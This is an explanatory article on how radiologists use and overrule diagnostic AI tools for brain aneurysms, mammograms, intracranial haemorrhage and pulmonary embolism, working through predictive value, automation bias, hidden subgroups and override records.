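In the experiment, half of the scans had only correct marks, a much larger share than a hospital would see if it ran the software on every suitable brain scan. Suppose 1,000 patients have the scan and 20 of them (2 per cent) have an aneurysm. A model with 90 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity would flag 18 of those 20. It would also flag 15 per cent of the 980 patients without an aneurysm, or 147 people.

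| | Aneurysm | No aneurysm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 147 | 165 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 833 | 835 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 18 out of 165, or about 11 per cent, so about eight of every nine flags are false. The model is still right about 851 of the 1,000 patients. Most of its flags are false because there are 49 people without an aneurysm for each person with one, so even a modest error rate among those without one produces far more false flags than true ones.

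These assumptions are close to published averages. Din, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier studies in *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence* and found a sensitivity of 91.2 per cent and a specificity of 83.5 per cent. Kim and colleagues use those figures and report a positive predictive value of 11.3 per cent, but the correct value is 10.1 per cent. They seem to have divided the true flags by the false flags instead of by all flags.

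The beginners' results also look worse when applied to the 1,000 patients. In the experiment, the marks helped them find about 11 more aneurysms and led them to recommend 12 more follow-ups for harmless spots, or about one extra follow-up for each extra aneurysm. If they responded to marks in the same way among the 1,000 patients, they would find another 31 per cent of the 18 flagged aneurysms, or between five and six. They would also recommend follow-up for another 40 per cent of the 147 falsely flagged patients, or about 59. That is roughly ten extra follow-ups for each extra aneurysm. The real ratio may be better, because beginners who saw that many false marks would probably learn to ignore more of them, though they might then ignore some correct marks too.

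Some of the beginners' extra suspicion seems reasonable, given the same numbers. A mark raises a patient's probability of having an aneurysm from 2 to 11 per cent, so a reader who can't identify the marked bump is right to move from "certainly not present" to "likely not present". The shift becomes automation bias when she gives the mark more weight than the software's record justifies, or stops looking for another explanation. Kim and colleagues describe the whole shift as automation bias, but their readers had no way to know how much weight to give a mark.

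### The same software on routine scans

Mueller and colleagues ran mdbrain on 1,761 routine brain scans from another Munich hospital. Doctors had ordered very few of these scans to look for an aneurysm. The software marked at least one spot on 387 scans (22 per cent). Specialists reviewed its 496 marks and were certain of an aneurysm at 37 of them (7.5 per cent). The share rises to 25.2 per cent if it includes every mark where they thought an aneurysm was possible, even if unlikely.

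Some of the false marks were easy to dismiss. Among the 854 patients whose scans general radiologists had reported, the software made 314 marks, and 111 of them weren't on an artery. The difficult marks were on small bumps that even specialists could not classify. The specialists thought 34 of the marked spots were unlikely to be aneurysms, but still recommended another MRI scan for 23 of them and catheter angiography for four. Like the beginners in the experiment, they were reluctant to let a patient go without being certain. Fear of being sued may add to this reluctance, since two of Kim's readers said they would feel compelled to follow up marks they doubted.

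A 66-year-old woman in Mueller's study had an unclear finding on her scan. She chose catheter angiography, which involves putting a tube into the arteries, over another MRI scan. The angiogram gave a definite answer: the finding was an infundibulum, which needed no treatment or further checks.

The study also strongly supports using the software. The more than 90 radiologists and neuroradiologists who wrote the original reports had left out 124 of the 137 findings that the specialists considered at least possible aneurysms. Many of these were tiny or doubtful, but the reports also left out 14 of the 16 certain aneurysms that the software marked in the general radiologists' group. In the experiment, qualified readers found nearly every aneurysm unaided, but they knew what they were looking for. A radiologist reading a scan ordered for a patient's memory loss may benefit much more from the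 marks.

The researchers estimated that a hospital would have to run the software on 24 scans to prompt one additional follow-up and on 221 to find one additional aneurysm that might be worth treating, or about nine follow-ups for each such aneurysm. The specialists could see the marks while they judged the scans, and they reviewed only a small random sample of the scans without marks. They would therefore have missed most of the aneurysms that the software had overlooked, so the study probably overstates the software's sensitivity.

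### Wrong suggestions and missing marks in mammography

In some tasks, bad advice can mislead even experienced readers. The evidence comes from mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, and may not carry over to MRI. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine a woman's next step in care, after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested grades were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

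When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups chose the right grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right in 19.8 per cent of cases, the moderately experienced in 24.8 per cent and the very experienced in 45.5 per cent. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* says the most experienced group had over 15 years' experience on average. Dratsch told the society he was surprised that the system had misled them too.

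These large falls don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. Every reading came with a suggestion, so part of the gap reflects help from the correct ones. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI system was also simulated, with an error rate far above that of products in clinical use. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

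The difference between the chest and breast departments in the field study may also explain why Dratsch's experienced readers deferred to the AI's errors and Kim's didn't. Kim's readers could check a mark by following the artery, but Dratsch's couldn't refute a BI-RADS grade by looking again. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The Munich experiment also didn't test what happens when the model misses an aneurysm. Kim's readers weren't very worried about this. Many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, although some warned that it could make radiologists complacent. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such misses using mammograms. Ten readers from the British national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later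 they assessed the same cases with a commercial model's marks.

On the 14 cancers that the model had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent (about ten cancers) without the model to 39 per cent (five or six) with it. On the 14 cases with false marks, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent, so they dismissed more harmless spots when the marks were shown. One reason may be that the model displays a score for each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked on their own. Only two did so when they could see the model's three marks, whose low scores (35, 35 and 10 out of 100) may have reassured them.

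All ten readers worked without the model first, so it's hard to separate its effect from that of a second reading. With the model, they found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which would also happen if they had simply become less willing to call women back for more tests. The eye-tracking offers some support for the researchers' view that the readers searched less thoroughly. On the missed cancers, their eyes paused 0.44 times per second with the model and 0.47 times without it, a small change compared with the loss of almost half the cancers they had found alone.

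A narrower search helps radiologists when the model has marked the cancer but hurts when it hasn't. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search (2025)*, another eye-tracking study of mammography, radiologists with a model's support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved.

An unmarked scan is very good evidence that the patient has no aneurysm. In the example of 1,000 patients, only two of the 835 with unmarked scans have one, so a radiologist could read hundreds of these scans in a row without missing an aneurysm, even if she searched them carelessly. Mueller and colleagues found that the software had missed one definite aneurysm, 2.7 mm across, which the original radiologist had reported without using the software.

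Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. They add that the total number of marks should not rise, since readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. For any one model, though, lowering the threshold to catch more disease also produces more false marks. If a lower threshold raised the aneurysm model's sensitivity from 90 to 95 per cent and cut its specificity from 85 to 75 per cent, the model would flag one more aneurysm among 1,000 patients, and 98 more people who have none. The neuroradiologists in Munich might have dismissed most of those extra flags, but the beginners recommended follow-up for 22 of 30 falsely marked spots.

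## Bleeding on head CT: unusual patients and the clinician's training to spot them

A triage tool changes the order in which radiologists open scans, whereas the aneurysm software marks a scan that the radiologist has already opened. Bleeding inside the skull, or intracranial haemorrhage, is an obvious use for triage because the blood can press on the brain and kill within hours. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) pooled 51 studies of such models and found a sensitivity of 94.5 per cent and a specificity of 95.3 per cent. Those averages may not hold for unusual patients, such as people who have had brain surgery, and radiologists learn to examine these patients with extra care.

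Prioritizing scans with a triage tool doesn't always speed up reporting. Enesco, in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*, describes a prospective study by Savage and colleagues (2024) in which reports on scans with bleeding took an average of 149.9 minutes with a triage tool and 147.1 minutes without it. The tool also didn't make the radiologists more accurate.

Fresh blood is denser than brain tissue, so it looks brighter on CT. Calcium, metal and the dura, the tough membrane that lines the skull and separates parts of the brain, also look bright. Thick bone can cause bright and dark streaks across the image. Over several weeks, blood fades until it looks as grey as the brain or darker. A model can therefore mistake other bright areas for blood or miss older blood that has faded.

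### Which patients the tools get wrong

Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic accuracy and failure mode analysis of a deep learning algorithm*, tested Aidoc, a commercial triage tool, on 3,605 consecutive emergency head scans at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They compared its results with the original neuroradiologist's reports. When the two disagreed, a resident and a second neuroradiologist decided which was right.

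The software missed bleeding in 27 of the 349 patients who had it and raised 74 false alarms. Ridley reports in *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?* that 77 per cent of the false alarms came from harmless dense findings. The original neuroradiologist missed six bleeds and raised four false alarms. These figures imply that the software and the neuroradiologist disagreed on 111 scans, and that the neuroradiologist was right about 101 of them. The researchers assumed that the two were correct whenever they agreed, so the figures leave out any bleed that both missed.

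Voter and his colleagues then did a failure analysis, a search for what the errors had in common. They used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an error while holding the others fixed. Age, earlier brain surgery, the type of bleeding and the number of bleeds were all linked to worse accuracy. The researchers also measured textures and other image features in the scans with bleeding and in those where the software and the report disagreed, but found no systematic difference that could explain the errors. A hospital could learn from this to be careful with patients who have had brain surgery, but not what in their scans causes the errors.

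The most informative recent study, *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), comes from Geneva. Over three months, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues sent a copy of every emergency head scan for suspected bleeding to Aidoc and hid the results from radiologists. Residents wrote the first reports as usual, senior radiologists checked them, and the final reports served as the reference standard. The study therefore shows how the software performs on ordinary emergency patients when its results can't influence the residents it is compared with.

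In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran Aidoc and two unnamed products on stored scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. The table shows Aidoc's results in all three places.

| | Wisconsin | Geneva | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 3,605 | 2,153 | 3,902 |
| Scans with bleeding | 9.7% | 15.4% | 4.5% |
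| Sensitivity | 92.3% | 84.0% | 90.3% |
| Specificity | 97.7% | 94.4% | 99.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 81.3% | 73.2% | 80.3% |

In Geneva the software missed 53 bleeds, and 27 of them were subdural haematomas, collections of blood between the dura and the brain. Many of the missed bleeds were only a few millimetres across or lay along the dura. Others were so old that they no longer looked bright on CT. The software found two of the eight chronic subdural haematomas, while the residents found all eight. Its sensitivity was 95.2 per cent for bleeding at multiple sites and 69.2 per cent for bleeding at one, partly because it only has to detect one bleed to flag the scan.

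The residents' overall sensitivity was 96.4 per cent. The comparison probably makes them look somewhat better than they were, because the senior radiologists started from the residents' reports. But an experienced radiologist also looked at the images the software had marked and found no bleed that the senior radiologists had missed.

The evidence about surgical patients is mixed. Thickened dura caused 35 of the 101 false alarms in Geneva, and the 14 miscellaneous causes included surgical material. But the software also flagged six of the 12 bleeds that the residents missed, and one of the six was blood left over after an operation. The Geneva results don't show accuracy separately for patients with earlier surgery, so they can't confirm or refute the link that Voter found.

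The Stockholm results provide even less evidence about these patients. The hospital has no neurosurgery department, and the researchers left out anyone with a head CT in the previous two months, which would exclude many people recovering from an operation. They also set out to exclude tumours, although their list of false marks includes 31 on meningiomas, tumours that grow from the membranes around the brain. Some other evaluations of haemorrhage tools exclude all patients with earlier brain surgery.

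### How radiologists learn to notice the unusual

Radiologists learn to recognize abnormalities mainly by seeing many normal scans. In Geneva, residents join the emergency section at the end of their second year, after rotations in brain and body CT, and a senior radiologist checks every report they write. Over thousands of scans, with their reports corrected, they learn how much healthy brains vary. They also learn ways to spot abnormalities, such as comparing the left half of the brain with the right. An experienced radiologist may notice that something is wrong before identifying it.

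An experiment with chest X-rays shows how fast this can happen. Kundel and Nodine (1975), in *Interpreting Chest Radiographs without Visual Search*, showed ten radiologists normal and abnormal X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes around the image. They still detected 70 per cent of the abnormalities, compared with 97 per cent when they had unlimited time. A CT scan has hundreds of slices, so nobody can take it in at a glance, but the same sense of what is normal presumably helps on each slice.

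Even trained clinicians can miss unusual findings when they are searching for something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the untrained observers saw the gorilla either.

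*The Invisible Breast Cancer* (Williams and colleagues, 2021) answered the fair objection that a gorilla is not a disease and so not a radiologist's concern. Fifty radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung cancer, and two-thirds of them missed a 9.1 cm breast mass in the last scan. When another 30 radiologists read the scans for any kind of abnormality, only 3 per cent missed the mass. Experience did not predict who would miss it.

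What radiologists notice thus depends heavily on what they are looking for. A flag for suspected bleeding could narrow their search in the same way by giving them a target, although neither experiment tested this. If so, they would be less likely to notice other unusual things about the patient, including those that might have made them doubt the flag.

### Rare for the clinician or rare in the training data

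An outlier case can be unusual for the radiologist, for the model, or for both, and the difference affects whose judgement deserves more weight.

Clinicians rarely see epidural haematomas, which are collections of blood between the skull and the dura. Geneva's emergency department had eight isolated cases in three months, and the Stockholm study recorded one among 256 findings. A resident at a small hospital may never have seen one outside a textbook, while a developer who collects scans from dozens of trauma centres can have hundreds.

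Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe the same problem in breast imaging. A radiologist may overlook a rare form of cancer because she has never seen it, while a model trained on large datasets may recognise it. This is a reason to take a surprising flag from the model seriously, provided the rare form was in its training data. In Geneva, however, the residents found all eight epidural haematomas, while the software found seven.

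The opposite example is a patient missing a large piece of skull, which surgeons sometimes remove to relieve pressure on a swollen brain. Radiologists at a neurosurgical centre see such patients every week and know how the brain bulges through the opening. If the developer excluded scans taken after surgery, the model's training data contains no such patients. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) explains why such gaps in the data are common even without deliberate exclusion. A dataset of hundreds of thousands of scans may contain only tens or hundreds with a particular disease, and these tend to show its most common variants.

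A radiologist judges whether a patient is unusual from the cases she has seen, and she usually can't look up what the model's training data contained. Her judgment is therefore a poor guide to whether the patient is unusual for the model. She may distrust the software on a rare bleed that it handles well, or trust it on a routine postoperative scan that is unlike anything in its training data.

### One surgical patient, flagged and unflagged

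Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a headache. Three weeks ago, surgeons opened the right side of his skull, drained a subdural haematoma and fixed the bone back in place with small metal plates. His CT scan now shows a bright strip, 3 mm thick, under the replaced bone. The strip could be dura that has thickened as it healed, or fresh blood against the dura.

The radiologist recognises the signs of surgery immediately, but she can't tell how they affected the model, because several different processes inside it could have produced the same output.

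| What the model did with the surgical changes | If it flagged the scan | If it did not flag the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Used them correctly | It distinguished fresh blood from healing dura | It distinguished healing dura from fresh blood |
| Ignored them | Something else raised the score, perhaps a real bleed elsewhere | Nothing else raised the score, and the strip had no effect even if it is blood |
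| Was misled by them | Healing dura or metal raised the score | The surgical changes lowered the score, although the strip is blood |

Suppose first that the tool flags the scan and shows a heatmap with colour over the strip. The colour makes it more likely that the strip influenced the model's output, but blood and thickened dura would lie in the same few millimetres, so she still doesn't know whether the flag is correct. If a scan from the day after the operation shows the same strip, equally thick and bright, it is probably not new bleeding. If there is no earlier scan, she can ask for another in a few hours and see whether the strip has grown.

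She also has to decide how much the flag should worry her in the meantime, so she needs to know the tool's accuracy in surgical patients. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients like this man, 20 have new bleeding and the tool flags 18 of them. If it falsely flags only 2 per cent of the other 80, as it might with ordinary patients, about nine in ten of its flags are right. If healing dura makes it falsely flag 30 per cent of them, it raises 24 false alarms and fewer than half of its flags are right, but a flag looks the same on her screen in either case.

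If the tool doesn't flag the man's scan, the scan keeps its place in the queue while flagged ones move ahead. When the radiologist opens it, she has no mark to check and must search every slice. The missing flag is less reassuring the more bleeds the tool misses. If it misses two of the 20 bleeds and raises few false alarms, about 2 or 3 per cent of the unflagged patients are bleeding. If it misses half of the bleeds, the figure is about 11 per cent, which is too high to send the man home without a careful reading. The second assumption is plausible, since the software in Geneva missed 27 of 65 patients whose only bleeding was subdural.

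Wrong outputs also take up time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a study in which false alarms lengthened the median reading time by 1 minute 14 seconds, and missed bleeds lengthened it by 1 minute 5 seconds. Radiologists seem to do some extra work when the software's output doesn't match the scan. A minute is probably enough for most false alarms. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025), a study of injured patients, traced 16 of 46 false alarms to calcium, nine to streaks from bone and seven to tumours. A radiologist can often recognise all three. The bright strip is harder because it may still be ambiguous even after a careful look.

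### Hidden subgroups

A tool can fail badly in surgical patients without its overall accuracy showing it. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 scans, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 come from unusual patients. The model is right about 95 per cent of the ordinary scans and 60 per cent of the unusual ones:

(950 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 932.5 / 1,000 ≈ 93 per cent

If the model had done equally well on both groups, its overall accuracy would have been 95 per cent. Being wrong about four in ten of the unusual patients lowers that accuracy by less than two percentage points. These patients make up 5 per cent of the test but account for 20 of the 67 or 68 errors, or about 30 per cent. Researchers call such a group a hidden subgroup, and the problem hidden stratification.

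Reporting the subgroup's results separately helps only if the subgroup is large enough. With 30 correct results out of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 46 to 72 per cent. With six out of ten, it runs from about 31 to 83 per cent, so the model could be nearly useless or fairly good.

*Failures Hiding in Success for Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Purkayastha, Trivedi and Gichoya, 2020) gives an example from bone X-rays. It describes models trained on a public collection of images labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

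| Abnormality | AUC |
|---|---|
| All abnormal images together | 0.91 |
| Metal hardware | 0.98 |
| Fractures | 0.86 |
| Joint degeneration | 0.76 |

The models ranked a degenerated joint above a normal one only about three times in four, but the overall figure of 0.91 hid this until researchers relabelled the images. Patients with metal in their bones, who have usually had surgery, were the easiest group. A metal plate is itself abnormal, so it helps a model separate normal from abnormal images. For a tool that detects haemorrhage, a plate is at best irrelevant. A radiologist therefore can't assume that a patient who looks strange to her is difficult for every model.

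The same arithmetic weakens a more optimistic claim about haemorrhage tools. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), a prospective study of three AI services at several hospitals, argues that the services are robust to image artefacts and the after-effects of surgery. Its evidence is that their accuracy fell within the published range on a set of scans that included such patients. But if there were few such patients, the services could have done badly on them and still had an overall accuracy within that range.

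Purkayastha and colleagues recommend that a radiologist and an engineer review a model's false positives and false negatives together, which they admit is difficult and expensive. Voter's failure analysis did something similar with statistics, and it could find the link with surgery only because someone had recorded which patients had had surgery. Even close review leaves some errors unexplained. In Stockholm, one of the unnamed products drew 17 boxes, and the reviewers could find no structure, calcium or artefact to explain them.

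### The broken leg, and the case against too many exceptions

A radiologist who knows something unusual about a patient may have to decide whether to overrule a model. The American psychologist Paul Meehl discussed the general question in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He imagined a formula that gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would set the formula aside, even if it has an excellent record, because broken legs are too rare to have affected the data behind it and their effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious.

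The argument works because the formula contains nothing about legs, and because a man with a freshly broken leg almost certainly stays at home. Recent brain surgery meets neither condition. The metal plates and healing dura were in the image the model analysed, so it may already have used them, and surgery can cause bleeding. The scan from the day after the operation comes much closer to meeting both conditions. If the tool analysed only the new scan, it can't have used the old one, and an identical strip on the old scan is strong evidence against new bleeding.

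Meehl himself thought that people find broken legs, or exceptions to a formula, too readily. He, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed comparisons of human judgement and statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). The formulas usually did at least as well as the experts. Experts who could see a formula's result and override it tended to identify too many exceptions, so they made more wrong changes than right ones. Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggested that experts might do better if they overrode less often, but noted that nobody had studied this adequately.

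In the hidden subgroup example, the model was right about 30 of the 50 unusual scans. A radiologist who noticed that these patients were unusual and reported the opposite of the model's finding each time would be right about only 20. Knowing that a model is unreliable for a certain kind of patient is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it isn't evidence that the model is wrong about a particular patient.

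The 1989 warning applies less clearly to radiologists who use haemorrhage tools. Many of the comparisons that Dawes and his colleagues reviewed came from psychology and psychiatry, where simple formulas beat experts who had no clear view of what they were judging, whereas a radiologist can see blood on a scan. In Wisconsin, the neuroradiologist was right in 101 of 111 disagreements with the software. In Geneva, the resident and the software disagreed about 53 of the patients who had bleeding, and the resident was right about 47 of them. Neither group had seen the software's output, so they weren't overriding it, but these results suggest that a well-trained reader who trusts her own reading over the software's will usually be right.

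Other readers have less of an advantage. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (2021) compared Aidoc with the first reports on 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals, some of which relied on radiologists working remotely. Of the 62 bleeds on which they disagreed, the reports were right about 33 and the software about 29. Of the bleeds the reports missed, 85 per cent were missed outside regular working hours. That may reflect tiredness or thin staffing, but a 40-hour week covers only about a quarter of all hours, so a large share would fall outside it anyway. If a radiologist in this position dismissed the software whenever it contradicted her, she would reject nearly as many correct findings of bleeding as she would keep.

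Järlevi and colleagues assume that the first reader accepts every correct flag and rejects every false one. On that assumption, they estimate that Aidoc could raise the first reader's sensitivity in Stockholm from 86.4 to 96.0 per cent without any new false alarms. The assumption may be nearly true for ordinary patients, because many of the false marks were on obvious artefacts or normal anatomy. It is least plausible for someone like the man with the bright strip. Researchers need records from routine use, such as those that exist for blood clots in the lungs, to learn how often radiologists overrule a tool when they can see its output, and how often they are right.

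### Software that detects unfamiliar scans

If radiologists can't tell which patients are unusual for a model, another program might. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. In its simplest form, the detector takes one measurement of a scan, such as its average brightness, and computes how far it is from the average of the training scans:

*d* = |*x* − *μ*| / *σ*

Here *x* is the new scan's value, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the training scans' values. If *d* exceeds a set threshold, the detector flags the scan as unfamiliar. Practical detectors do the same with hundreds of measurements, often taken from inside the diagnostic model, and account for correlations between them.

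To test a detector, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar scans. They often set the threshold so that the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of one group, then count its errors in the other. Vasiliuk and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, used this measure on CT and MRI scans that differed in ways that occur in hospitals. The best existing method had an average error rate of 31 per cent. A much simpler one, which just compared how many dark and bright points each scan contained, had a rate of 25 per cent. The researchers judged none of the existing methods good enough.

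Newer results are better for some scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Random Forest-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Robust Lung Cancer Segmentation*, built a detector of unfamiliar scans for a model that outlines lung cancers on CT. On the same measure, its error rate was below 0.1 per cent for scans of the abdomen, about 18 per cent for chest scans with blood clots and about 28 per cent for chest scans with COVID-19. The detector was almost perfect at recognising the wrong part of the body, which a radiologist would notice anyway, but had more trouble with chest scans that showed an unexpected disease. A head CT after surgery is probably also hard to detect, because most of the head still looks ordinary.

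A hospital might instead rely on the diagnostic model's own confidence. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) used 2,960 head scans from Würzburg to investigate whether a haemorrhage model's confidence score could serve as a threshold for clinical use. Such a score can help separate clear cases from borderline ones. But, as with the lung nodule model's 0.87, a high score doesn't mean the scan resembles the training data.

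Even a fairly good detector of unfamiliar scans would leave the radiologist with most of the work of checking the model's diagnoses. If a detector recognised 48 of the 50 unusual scans in the earlier example and raised a false warning on a quarter of the 950 ordinary ones (about 238), she would see a warning on 286 of the 1,000 scans. The diagnostic model would be wrong about 31 of those, or 11 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of the scans without a warning. She would have good reason to read the 286 more carefully, but the model would still be right about 255 of them.

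## Blood clots in the lungs on CT: five years of accepting and overruling a model

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how often radiologists overrule a model when they can see its output. It draws on the records of a large American hospital system where radiologists had used a commercial model for up to five years to look for blood clots in the lungs.

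A pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, kills more than 30 per cent of untreated patients and fewer than 10 per cent of treated ones. The usual treatment is a blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding, so a false diagnosis can also do harm. Radiologists look for clots on a CT scan with an injected dye that makes the arteries bright white. A clot appears as a dark gap.

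The records cover 117,063 of these scans, which 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites began using the model at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, and the researchers had its output for 53,880 scans.

### What the radiologists saw and how often they agreed

When the model detected a clot, the software moved the scan to the top of the reading queue and displayed a bright orange alert. The alert included the key slice, with a heatmap over the suspicious area, so a radiologist could check it much as they would check a circled nodule. Other scans got a grey symbol and kept their place. The software was meant partly for triage, but it mostly worked as a second reader, because in 99.7 per cent of cases a typical radiologist had already opened the scan before the alert arrived.

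Radiologists reported a clot in 84 per cent of the scans the model flagged and no clot in 97 per cent of those it didn't flag. Those averages give each radiologist equal weight; weighting each scan equally, as the table does, raises the second figure to 98 per cent.

| Per 10,000 scans | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged a clot | 892 | 174 | 1,066 |
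| Model flagged nothing | 157 | 8,777 | 8,934 |

Radiologists overruled the model about equally often in each direction, 174 and 157 times. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the model's negative results more readily than its positive ones, but the percentages overruled differ so much mainly because there are eight times as many unflagged scans as flagged ones.

Two readers who never saw each other's answers would show a similar gap. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a clot, and each reader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the second reader will agree with 75 per cent of the first reader's positive results and 97 per cent of the negative ones. The gap in the hospital records is therefore weak evidence of whether the model influenced anyone.

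### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags over time

Radiologists rejected about 30 per cent of the model's flags in the first year but only about 12 per cent by the second, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun to defer to the model. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both possibilities and don't choose between them.

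Both could produce exactly the same figures. The table shows two invented hospitals, each with 100 flags a year.

| | Hospital where radiologists learn | Hospital where radiologists defer |
|---|---|---|
| Real clots among the 100 flags | 88 | 70 |
| Flags rejected in year one | 30 (12 false, 18 real) | 30 (all false) |
| Flags rejected in year two | 12 (all false) | 12 (all false) |
| Wrong decisions about flags | 18, then none | None, then 18 |

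Radiologists at the first hospital stop dismissing real clots, while those at the second start treating people who have no clot. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how many of the model's flags were real clots, which the hospital records don't show.

Published accuracy figures for similar models don't show how accurate this one was. The study cites pooled results of 88 per cent sensitivity and 86 per cent specificity. If one patient in ten has a clot, a model with that accuracy would flag about 21 of every 100 scans. The model in this study flagged fewer than 11, so its accuracy must have been different.

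A panel of experts could supply the missing information by rereading a random sample of each year's flagged scans, including both accepted and rejected flags, without seeing the model's output or the original report. The hospitals could also hide the alert on a random tenth of scans to see what radiologists conclude without it, though the panel would still have to judge whether the radiologist or the model was right.

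Radiologists kept reporting clots in 2 to 3 per cent of unflagged scans throughout, which is slight evidence against general deference. If they had stopped thinking for themselves, they would presumably have reported fewer. But they may have deferred only to the alerts. It is uncomfortable to dismiss an orange warning and risk being wrong, and the researchers list fear of liability as a third possible cause.

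Learning and deference are both hard to reconcile with the number of diagnoses. If radiologists accepted another 18 of every 100 flags and nothing else changed, they should have diagnosed clots in about two more patients per 100 scans. The monthly rate of diagnosis varied between 7 and 14 per cent with no visible shift, averaging 10.1 per cent before the rollout and 10.3 per cent after it. That variation could hide a two-point rise from the first year to the second, but some of the fall in rejections may have other causes. During these years the developer improved the interface, five of the eight sites started using the model only in July 2020 or later, and radiologists joined and left.

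### Differences between radiologists

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected about half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them. Part of this difference may be chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month, which works out at about seven flags a year. If every radiologist saw seven flags a year and had the same 16 per cent chance of rejecting each one, about 30 per cent of them would reject none in a year and about 9 per cent would reject three or more.

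The 42 busiest radiologists read over three-quarters of the scans for which the model's output was available. Their individual rejection rates would be a much better guide to real differences in judgement, but the study reports only their average, 16 per cent.

Radiologists' experience was not clearly related to how often they rejected flags, although in the aneurysm experiment false marks swayed beginners most. Women rejected 11.6 per cent of flags and men 18.0 per cent. That difference is only just statistically significant, and it is one of many comparisons in the study.

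The software also recorded whether a radiologist hovered the mouse pointer over an alert to look at the key image. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Alerts the group hovered over | Flags the group rejected |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 19.1% |
| 17.8% | 12.3% |
| 26.3% | 9.1% |
| 44.5% | 19.2% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group ignored the model and relied on their own reading, while the last group examined its evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. That is plausible, but disagreement may instead lead to hovering. A radiologist who has found no clot has more reason to hover over an alert and see what the model marked, so radiologists who often disagree with the model would also hover more. One who doesn't hover may have already found the clot in the scan. The log also records every hover as lasting one minute,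 so a glance can't be distinguished from a careful look.

### Why the later scans don't show who was right

Few of the disagreements between the radiologist and the model were followed by a second scan that might help settle them. Of the 35,896 patients whose first scan the model had analysed, 1,375 (3.8 per cent) had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist and the model had disagreed on the first scan for only 74 of those 1,375.

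| What happened at the first scan | Patients | Second scan: both found a clot | Second scan: neither found a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist found a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected the model's flag | 26 | 8 | 17 | 1 |
| Radiologist reported a clot the model hadn't flagged | 48 | 7 | 26 | 15 |

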